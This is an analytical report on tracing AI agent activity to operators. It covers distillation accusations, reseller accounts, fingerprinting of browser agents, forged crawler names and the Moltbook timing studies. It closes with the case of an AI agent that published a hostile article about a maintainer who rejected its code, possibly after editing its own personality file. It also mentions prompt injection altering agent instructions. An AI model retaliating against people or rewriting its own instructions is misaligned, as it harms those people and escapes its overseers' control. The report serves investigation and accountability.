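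The timing evidence against MiniMax may be weaker than the metadata. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but many ordinary customers would also have wanted the newest model. A close match between the traffic's timing and MiniMax's unannounced plans would have been stronger evidence than a match with its public roadmap, which anyone could read.

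Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. The accusation against DeepSeek has some separate support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered press enquiries when it was published. A lack of response is not an admission, particularly when a company has no account list or technical record to respond to.

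### The accusations against Alibaba

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare gives the dates as April 22 to June 5 and quotes Anthropic's description of the operators as "affiliated with" Alibaba, which doesn't specify whether they were employees, contractors or a subsidiary.

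By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Anthropic now attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

The peak works out to up to 860 exchanges per account per day, compared with an average of about 26 in the campaign that Anthropic reported in June. The comparison is rough because it sets a peak against an average, but a campaign can evidently be very large without using many accounts. A fraud team that ranked clusters by number of accounts could miss the busiest one.

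Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the June accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, but neither point concerns who controlled the accounts.

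China's government responded more directly when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, released in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of the ministry's statement, summarises the statement as denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Distillation could be widespread in both countries whether or not Chinese companies had distilled American models.

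EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory that US agencies issued on September 8. The advisory makes the accusation more credible if the agencies had evidence of their own. But some of their evidence may have come from Anthropic, which said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities.

### What can a reader check?

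Anthropic said it published its February findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It described the evidence and gave totals and an approximate example of a prompt, but readers could not check whether two accounts shared a card or whether a staff profile matched the metadata. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. That doesn't make the attribution wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone independent examine the records.

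OpenAI published somewhat more about a case involving posts on X. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Users in both clusters wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's network address.

The first cluster produced comments and comic strips claiming that data centres were raising American electricity bills. OpenAI judged that the cluster's users were likely on the social media team of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They had asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, and uploaded one that explained how to influence public opinion and set up accounts that platforms would not detect. One report about Facebook recommended having backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate, so its writers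 clearly knew that platforms look for shared attributes.

Users in the second cluster criticised American tariffs and technology policy. They asked about protests, petitioners and police incidents in terms that OpenAI associated with China's public security system. One called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for organised commenters. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely supporting the Communist Party's interests but could not establish which institution they belonged to. It was right not to name one, because a contractor or an enthusiastic supporter could use the same vocabulary.

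Readers can check different parts of this case to different degrees:

| Claim | What OpenAI published | What only OpenAI can check |
|---|---|---|
| The posts appeared on X | Screenshots and hashtags | – |
| ChatGPT produced their text and images | Screenshots of the finished posts | Prompts and answers |
| The users were probably in China | A description of their language and VPN use | Login records |
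| The first group probably worked for a government contractor | A summary of its work reports | The reports themselves |

OpenAI also linked the second cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None had posted text that OpenAI could trace to its models, so it relied on public behaviour. One of them reposted ChatGPT-written text from the second campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. An outsider could have tested this link while the accounts were online. X appears to have suspended the ones that quoted the post, which supports the view that they were inauthentic but makes the evidence harder to re-examine.

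Even OpenAI could see only part of the operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such groups may use several AI models at different stages of their work. A provider can therefore accurately list the group's accounts on its own service and still not see the whole campaign.

### How resale hides the operator

Even when a provider identifies an account correctly, its holder may not have written the prompts. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories accessed Claude through proxy services, which buy or create accounts and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say whether these were among the 24,000 accounts it reported. If they were, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller rather than a laboratory.

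Okta investigated a smaller reseller called Poison Claude, whose own status page listed 872 active users in 2026. An operator who used such a service to run an agent would leave the following trail:

1. The operator pays the reseller in cryptocurrency and receives an API key, a string of characters that lets software use the service.
2. The agent sends its prompts to the reseller's server instead of directly to the model provider.
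3. The reseller forwards each prompt through one of its pooled accounts, often one bought for its free credits.
4. The provider's log shows the pooled account and, unless the reseller forwards the original address, the reseller's server.

A fraud team could use shared cards, devices and addresses to find many of the pooled accounts, but these would only identify the reseller. To identify the operator, the team would need the reseller's records, which might contain only a cryptocurrency payment and an IP address. If the team treated the whole pool as one operator, it would blame hundreds of customers for what one of them did.

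Poison Claude advertised that it used free credits from Amazon's cloud service, which offers Claude to its own customers. Amazon holds those customers' sign-up and payment records, so an investigator may need evidence from the model provider, the cloud company and the reseller.

The prompts may still distinguish one customer from another. If an agent sends the same unusual instructions with every request, a provider could recognise them across hundreds of pooled accounts. Anthropic may have separated the laboratories' requests from other traffic this way, although it has not explained its process. The method would work poorly for telling apart operators who use the same ready-made agent, because their instructions would be nearly identical.

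If an operator uses a stolen key, the log leads to the key's owner, as in the hijackings that Symantec described. A sudden change in address, volume or subject can help the provider separate the thief's requests from the owner's. An account created for resale has no earlier legitimate use to compare against. One seller told Okta that such accounts were less likely to be shut down than hacked ones. He had a record of cheating his customers, but his claim is plausible because a created account has no rightful owner to complain. Identity checks at sign-up would make these accounts more expensive, but a reseller could still pay somebody to pass them.

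The longest chain between an account and its operator appears in accusations Anthropic made in September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports the allegation that Chinese laboratories sent their customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own. If one of those customers ran an agent that harassed somebody, investigators could use Anthropic's log to trace the activity through a fake account to the laboratory. Only the laboratory's customer records would show who had deployed the agent, and that person might not have known Claude was involved.

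## Can a website tell which AI agent is visiting?

A website receives every request a visiting agent sends it, but it doesn't have the payment and account records that a model provider keeps. If the agent uses a web browser, the site can also run code inside that browser and record what happens on the page. In 2026, three research teams tested whether this information is enough to tell agents from people or from one another.

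### Network traffic, browser properties and behaviour

Before a browser loads a secure page, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Each request then carries headers, short lines that describe the browser and what it wants. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-source agent Browser Use broke the rules for these headers in 89% of its requests. In one kind of violation, the header on a request for an embedded picture indicates that no page asked for the picture. A normal browser would never send such a request. Other network traits depend more on the computer than on the agent. Browser Use and another open-source agent, Skyvern, listed a different encryption method first than the other four agents in the study did, probably because of the machines they ran on.

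Code on the page can read the browser's properties, such as its screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent, which runs on remote computers rather than the user's, always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. The agent also pasted text with Ctrl+V when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

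The same code can time keystrokes, scrolling, clicks and mouse movements. Most agents work in a loop, which gives them an unusual rhythm. The agent captures the page as a screenshot or as code, sends it to the language model, waits for a reply and carries out the action the model chose. The timings therefore show a pause while the model works, followed by a very fast burst of activity. A simple script has no model to wait for, so it can run at whatever pace its programmer set. A person reads and moves the mouse at the same time, and types unevenly.

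In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents that typed with individual keystrokes averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, while people left much longer and more variable gaps. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Kang and colleagues saw long gaps between bursts of requests from ChatGPT's agent, though the agent may have been waiting for a person's confirmation during some of them.

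Some agents leave a website much less evidence. The security company Cequence (2026) describes agents in live traffic that sent requests directly, often from home internet addresses and with valid login details. They never ran the page's code, so the site could examine only their network traffic and its timing. Cequence, which sells network-based detection, overstates its case when it says that "AI agents do not run browsers", because every agent in the three studies used one.

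### What the three studies found

Wang et al. and Kang et al. tried to recognise agent products. Lugoloobi, Marro et al. (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) tried to recognise the language model inside an agent. They ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that shows pages to a model and carries out the actions it chooses, so that any differences in behaviour would come from the models.

All three teams reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that does badly on either measure gets a low score.

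| | Wang and colleagues | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or models | Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern | 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from the makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT |
| Sessions | 1,000 per agent, and 546 by 56 students | 1,050 per model | 30 per agent, 30 by people, and 30 for each of three traditional web crawlers |
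| Features | 418 browser properties, 50 behavioural | 41 behavioural | About 190, covering request timing, network traffic and behaviour |
| Average F1 | 0.82 from browser properties, 0.999 from behaviour, 1.00 from both | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.85 from network traffic or request timing, 1.00 from behaviour |
| People mistaken for agents | None, using both kinds of feature | Not tested | None, using behaviour |
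| Agents absent from training | Not tested | Usually better than guessing, but unreliable | Not tested |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.63 to 0.80 from behaviour, 0.93 to 0.97 from both | 0.41 to 0.56 on the same site, 0.26 to 0.30 on another | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, went shopping and replied to a forum thread. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. When the classifier used only browser properties, it made many errors because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical on the same Mac. It labelled all three as Atlas, the agent that most often had those properties in the training data.

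Behaviour separated these agents almost perfectly, and the classifier made no errors when it used both kinds of feature. About 109 of the test sessions would have been human. The result is encouraging, but each student contributed about ten sessions, so if the researchers split the sessions at random, the classifier had already trained on other sessions from nearly every student in the test set. All the students also attended one university, and older or disabled people may use a mouse and keyboard quite differently.

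Kang and colleagues sent agents and people through seven pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. They trained a classifier on 29 runs of each kind of visitor, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every run. The large companies' agents were hard to tell apart by their network traffic, which was almost identical. The classifier never correctly identified Gemini's agent from its encryption settings or its headers, but it identified every agent and person correctly from their behaviour.

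That perfect score is partly due to the puzzles, because the behavioural features included which pages a visitor opened and which tasks it completed. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The agents' behaviour would not differ in such convenient ways on an ordinary shop or forum.

Everyone in the study also used the researchers' laptop, which kept participants' own network addresses out of the logs. The classifier scored over 0.95 at recognising people from network traffic, but it may largely have been recognising that laptop. Thirty people are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 30 people would still produce no false positives about one time in five.

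Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models answer questions from Wikipedia and find products on Amazon, using the real websites. Their headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average F1 across all the models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the tasks, while guessing would have scored about 0.07. This is impressive for a method that ignores addresses, headers and browser properties, but roughly a quarter of its labels were wrong.

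Timing was the most informative feature. Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered the classifier's scores, but they largely recovered after it trained on delayed sessions. An operator who adds such delays would therefore gain little against a site that has trained its classifier on them.

The method also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and keystrokes, and 0.72 after 100. Kang and colleagues achieved an F1 above 0.6 after only three requests by including network traffic, which a site can examine immediately. But their test included crawlers, which are easy to recognise, and they did not try to identify which model an agent was using.

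### Unfamiliar agents, updates and people's own browsers

Real websites will get visits from agents that their classifiers were not trained to recognise. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues built have no category for these, so they would label a new agent as either a familiar one or a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this problem by leaving one model at a time out of training and checking whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. The best result was for GPT-5.4, with an AUC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. Seed-2.0-Lite, usually among the easiest models to identify when included in training, scored only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it was trained on.

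Changing the harness lowered scores even more. With six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored 0.10 to 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need example sessions for each combination of model and harness it wants to recognise. A security company could afford to collect these for popular products, since Lugoloobi and colleagues gathered all their main data in about three days and spent $2,890 on access to commercial models. It could not collect them for an operator's private harness.

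Unfamiliar tasks also cause errors. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on shopping and forum sessions and tested it on flight bookings, its F1 score based on behaviour fell to 0.63. Adding browser properties raised the score to 0.97, but the agents had used the same test computers for every task. Those properties might help much less on computers not in the training data.

None of the three research teams trained a classifier on one version of a product and tested it on a later one, but comparing their studies suggests that this would cause problems. When Wang and colleagues tested Skyvern, it used keystrokes for only the last 20 characters of a long text and filled in the rest all at once. Kang and colleagues recorded no keystrokes when Skyvern filled in a form. Kang and colleagues may have used a newer version or different settings, but either way a rule based on Wang and colleagues'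 earlier study would have failed. A user's instructions can also change the evidence. Claude for Chrome normally filled in each field all at once, but switched to keystrokes when Wang and colleagues told it to type.

Agents that run in people's own browsers are even harder to identify. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension that works on the user's computer and connects from their home or office. If someone reads a site in the morning and sends the agent back in the afternoon, the two visits may have the same address and browser properties and differ only in behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' data, no student had the same browser properties as an agent, but they warn that this was because the students and agents used different computers. None of the studies included sessions in which a person and an agent took turns, such as when the person logs in and the agent does the shopping.

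Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free bot controls, some of which were designed for crawlers, on seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, but they had trained it on those same agents.

### Scanners that pose as AI bots

Sites often rely on a simpler clue, the name in a visitor's user-agent header, although anyone can copy it. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that a scanner had posed as 32 AI bots, including crawlers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while it searched websites for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes the activity to one actor. A site owner who trusted the names would have mistaken one scanner for 32 AI products,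 and might have accused OpenAI or Anthropic of trying to steal passwords.

The security company GreyNoise had published a detailed analysis of similar forgeries in August. Between July 28 and August 23, six AI crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity arrived from the same 824 addresses. The forged name for Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, matched the real one character for character. But three other checks exposed the fakes:

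- None of the 824 addresses was on the lists that the four companies publish for their crawlers.
- Visitors using the six names never requested robots.txt, the file in which a site sets out its rules for crawlers. The real ClaudeBot requested that file more than any other, and never asked for a file of passwords or keys.
- One of the names was Google-Extended, which appears in robots.txt files but which no Google crawler sends. All 263,849 sessions that used it were therefore fake.

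The six names also shared one network fingerprint, which had appeared with more than 1,500 different user-agent names over 90 days. GreyNoise notes that this fingerprint identifies the software, not the machine, so several people using the same tool could have produced it. The better evidence for a single controller is that the six names came from the same addresses in almost identical volumes, as they would if one program were rotating through a list. GreyNoise did not name anyone responsible.

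Such forgeries are common. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a fake GrokBot and a trap that offers such visitors files containing fake cloud credentials. Any attempt to use the credentials triggers an alert, which can link the visit to a later break-in attempt.

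A website can also mistake a malicious bot for an AI agent, or an AI agent for an ordinary browser. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that 414,210 visits to one marketplace used an AI agent's name to hide credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts. In another case, a real agent passed as an ordinary desktop browser.

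GreyNoise recommends accepting a crawler only if its network fingerprint and address both match those of the real crawler. This check works for services that run on a company's own machines, but an agent in someone's home browser has no published address to check. A cryptographic signature could prove which service sent a request, but agents do not have to sign their requests.

### Why a product is not an operator

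A site that avoids all these errors and correctly identifies a visitor as ChatGPT Agent still doesn't know who the operator is. Wang and colleagues put the product's paying user base at 50 million, and any of those customers could be the operator. The site can now ask OpenAI to look for a session at the right time, but only OpenAI's account records can show whose it was.

An investigator who identifies an open-source agent may still not know whom to ask for logs. Browser Use, for example, works with models from many companies, so the investigator would also have to identify the model. If anyone can download that model, there might be no provider with a log. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran nine of their 14 models on their own machines.

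A fingerprint can sometimes help a website tell whether several visits share a controller. Agents on a user's own computer reveal that computer's browser properties, so an unusual combination of fonts and screen size across ten accounts may point to one machine. A match is much weaker evidence when the agent runs in the cloud. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 97% of Manus sessions had identical browser properties, which came from the remote computers that Manus uses. Ten accounts that share those properties could easily belong to ten unrelated customers.

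## Can outsiders tell whether an agent acted alone or on a person's orders?

Investigators who find an agent's operator may still not know whether that person ordered its actions. This question became prominent with Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Some observers took the posts as signs that the agents were developing their own ideas, while others suspected that people were behind the posts.

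Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Each agent has text files that describe its personality and the tasks to do when it wakes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous, because people write these files. By that standard, almost no agent acts alone. A narrower question is whether a person stepped in to prompt a particular post.

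### What the leaked database showed

On January 31, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit registrations, so one person could create a huge number of agents with a simple script.

The average doesn't show how many agents a typical owner has. *MoltGraph* (2026) found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's creator, who had made many of them for maintenance and testing, and no more than four linked to any other account. Another dataset lists 55,932 agents that had posted or commented and 18,651 owner accounts, about three agents per owner. Most of the 1.5 million agents probably never posted anything.

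Moltbook's database could help an investigator find an agent's owner, but not learn who had decided what the agent posted. According to Wiz, people could post under an agent's name by sending the site an ordinary web request, and the site did not check whether an AI had written the text. The database also exposed every agent's secret keys, so a stranger could have posted as any agent. Wiz was also able to edit an existing post. Until Moltbook's team fixed these flaws, a post could have come from the agent, its owner or somebody unconnected with either.

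### A test based on timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University proposed a way to detect human prompting from the public timestamps of posts. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 if all the intervals are equal. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

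Here are two invented agents with the same average interval:

| Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

In the second row, four intervals are 3 hours below the mean and one is 12 hours above it. The squares of these differences average 36, so the standard deviation is 6, and 6 ÷ 4 is 1.5.

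Li's results changed considerably between the draft of February 7 and the latest version:

| | February draft | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Agents in the dataset | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed for a result | 3 | 5 |
| Agents tested | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Undecided | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The higher minimum number of posts probably explains much of the fall in the autonomous share. An agent with three posts has only two intervals, which can easily be similar by chance. If such an agent posted at random times, the test would class it as autonomous between a third and a half of the time, depending on which formula for the standard deviation Li used.

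The latest version gives no result for the 46,094 agents with fewer than five posts. The test left about 88% of all the agents unclassified, counting both these and the undecided ones.

### Did the outage confirm the test?

Nobody had a list of which posts people had prompted, so in the February draft Li compared timing with other possible signs of human involvement. For example, owners with no followers on X, who might be using throwaway accounts, made up 18.3% of the owners of agents with the most regular timing and 28.5% of the owners of those with the least regular. The association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1).

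In the latest version, the association between timing and signs in the posts' content was 0.04, which could easily be chance. Li concluded that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. They may, but the result would be the same if timing did not measure human influence at all.

Li therefore relied mainly on an outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that the agents run by people had returned first, as the theory predicted.

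The outage is a much weaker check than these figures suggest, because it could have made agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours but has one gap of 44 hours. With nine normal intervals and one long one, the mean is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the ratio is 1.5 and the test classifies the agent as human-influenced. Even an agent that kept to this schedule for the rest of the fourteen days would score just above 1.0. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second, but doesn't describe removing the gap caused by the outage. Agents that posted before the outage and soon after it would have had this gap in their records, so many of them would have looked irregular regardless of who was prompting them.

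The comparison has other problems. The overall figure of 36.9% matches the smaller sample in the February draft, but in the latest version 54.8% of agents were irregular. Li's start and end times for the outage are almost 68 hours apart, not 44, and Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. Li also says regular posting rose after the restart because scheduled agents needed no reconnection and returned before people did, which contradicts the main argument.

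Li's best-known conclusion was that none of Moltbook's six viral themes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous agent. The test could classify the first poster for only four of the six themes, and of those, three were irregular and one was undecided. Only 15.3% of the tested agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would have included no autonomous ones about half the time. People may well have started these themes, but the timing of the first posters' activity is weak evidence that they did.

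### Irregular agents that were too fast for people

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) later challenged the idea that irregular timing indicates a person. The study collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. It classed 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of that period as irregular. Yet these agents typically waited less than four minutes between actions, and many waited less than one. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

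No person could have typed those posts and comments. The agents posted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, so the intervals between posts had a high coefficient of variation even though nobody prompted each post. A language model also can't write successive replies 0.012 seconds apart, so the busiest account was probably running many processes at once or sending text in batches.

The two studies used different tests. Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and counted values of 0.7 or higher as irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues also chose the most active agents, which were the most likely to be running unusually fast software. Their result shows that a program can produce irregular timing, but because of these differences, it doesn't show how many of Li's human-influenced agents were misclassified.

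Ordinary scheduled agents can also look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has an even chance of posting each time. The gaps between its posts will be 4, 8, 12 or more hours, and over many posts its ratio will be about 0.71, which Li would leave undecided. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it woke.

Schedules also break down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers ran their own Moltbook agents and set them to wake every 20 minutes for a week. This should have produced 504 sessions per agent, but the paper reports about 400. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems, occasionally at a different frequency.

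Regular timing is better evidence, but only of automation. Li argues that a person would find it hard to keep up a steady rhythm over dozens of posts. That is true of someone posting by hand, but anyone can write the posts in advance and schedule a program to publish one every four hours. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) says that regular timing can be decisive evidence of a machine, while irregular timing only suggests a person, because an autonomous agent may have many reasons to post off schedule.

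Automated accounts can also follow a person's orders. Li found four accounts that together posted 131,399 comments, nearly a third of those collected in the first ten days. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li judged that one person controlled all four. If so, the comments were both automated and directed by a person, and a test that sorts agents into "autonomous" and "human" has no category for that.

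### Why public data cannot settle a single case

Better timing tests might reduce these errors, but *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same university, argues that no test of public data can settle the question for a single post. According to the paper, the post's origin is not identifiable, meaning that everything an observer can see is compatible both with the agent acting alone and with a person directing it.

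For any post that an agent wrote by itself, the argument goes, an operator could have privately told an agent to write about the same topic, in the same style and at about the same time. The public record of the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies could be identical in both cases, so an observer could not tell from that record whether the agent acted alone or on orders.

This argument depends on several assumptions:

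- Operators can give agents any instructions they like, and outsiders cannot see them.
- The operator gave the instructions before the observer began watching.
- The agent can follow them well enough to produce the same post.
- The observer has only public data.

Zerhoudi and colleagues call their claim a conjecture and only sketch an argument for it. They also simplify the label to 0 or 1, although real instructions range from "be helpful" to the exact words of a post. They reason that an observer who can't tell the two extremes apart can't make finer distinctions either.

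The argument is a convincing reason not to be certain, but it does not make all explanations equally likely. Suppose an investigator begins with even odds, then sees behaviour that is four times as likely from an agent acting alone as from one under orders. The odds that the agent acted alone become four to one, a probability of 80%. It is difficult to find out whether four is the right figure, because that requires cases where somebody knows what the operator did. Neither Li nor Zerhoudi and colleagues had such cases.

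Outsiders can still partly attribute an action under some conditions, most usefully when an agent reacts quickly to an unexpected event. If the agent responds before a person could have written and sent an instruction, it probably chose that response itself. A slow reaction is inconclusive, because an autonomous agent may have been idle. Even a fast reaction doesn't rule out a standing order, such as an instruction written weeks earlier to attack anyone who rejects the agent's work.

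Agents may also reveal information about their operators. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched 370,737 posts using simple text patterns and found apparent disclosures of private information, such as passwords, locations or an operator's identity, in 26.8% of them. Such a disclosure may help identify the operator, but it is weak evidence that the operator ordered the post, because an agent acting alone could disclose the same details.

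Large groups are easier to study than single posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked agents by signals such as a verified email address and a confirmed owner, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. "One-shot" agents made up 18% of the top group and 52% of the bottom group. With almost 19,000 agents in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers did not know which agents were under orders, so the study does not show whether agents with better credentials, which did behave differently, are more or less autonomous.

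The limit would largely disappear if observers could read the instructions. A platform could require operators to publish their agents' configuration files, although an operator could still send private messages. The files can also change without the operator's involvement. Lewis notes that a stranger can make an agent edit its own personality file through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. The agent may then be following the stranger's orders.

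### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The same uncertainty arose over an attack on a real person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent responded with an angry article about his character, which Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), his first post about the incident.

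Shambaugh initially thought the operator might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its personality file. He also considered that the agent might have decided to retaliate by itself, perhaps after editing that file. Willison (2026) was also unsure how autonomous the attack had been, because an operator could easily prompt a bot to do this.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh then assembled the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. The Shamblog calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

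The record is good evidence that no single person was running the account by hand, because that person would have needed to sleep. It is much weaker evidence that the agent acted without orders, since an operator could have sent one in a few seconds. Shambaugh acknowledged that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. He also tried to analyse the agent's activity by time of day, but the agent was often answering other people, so the results mostly reflected when American users were active.

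The operator came forward anonymously later that month in a post on the agent's blog, describing the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator claimed to have sent it mostly short messages, such as "respond how you want", and to have neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. One sentence in the post reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the rest suggests that the operator accidentally left out "not".

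The operator says their only response to the criticism that followed was to tell the agent, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary", but also "Don't be an asshole". There was no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had been added. If the operator wrote that line, they might have encouraged the attack without ordering it.

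Shambaugh then put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without orders | 75% | It researched and wrote faster than a person could, its style resembled AI writing, and it later apologised |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward |
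| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No such attack by an agent had happened before, and people had reportedly posed as agents on Moltbook |

These odds are one person's judgement and don't come from a tested method. They seem reasonable for the third explanation, since 59 hours of steady activity would be hard to fake by hand. The choice between the first two depends much more on whether the operator is telling the truth. Most of the evidence for the first, including the AI writing style and the speed, would look the same if the operator had sent a single message asking for the attack.

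Shambaugh's evidence for the third explanation included a report that people posing as bots had produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure of 54.8%, which is the share of tested agents with irregular timing, not of the site's activity. Irregular timing does not mean that people were posing as those agents. The 5,387 agents concerned were less than 10% of the agents in Li's dataset.

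Evidence supports part of the operator's statement. It appeared on the agent's blog, so its writer evidently had access to the agent's accounts. It contained spelling mistakes and used a different style of apostrophe from the agent's posts, which suggests that a person wrote it in a separate program. But neither clue reveals the writer's name or whether the statement is true.

The personality file is harder to check. The agent published a copy that matched the operator's, apart from a few missing lines at the end. The match is weak evidence that the file is genuine because the operator could have controlled both posts, and The Shamblog accepts that the file may be invented. The public has only the finished text, without a dated history that would show when the combative lines appeared and perhaps whether the agent added them.

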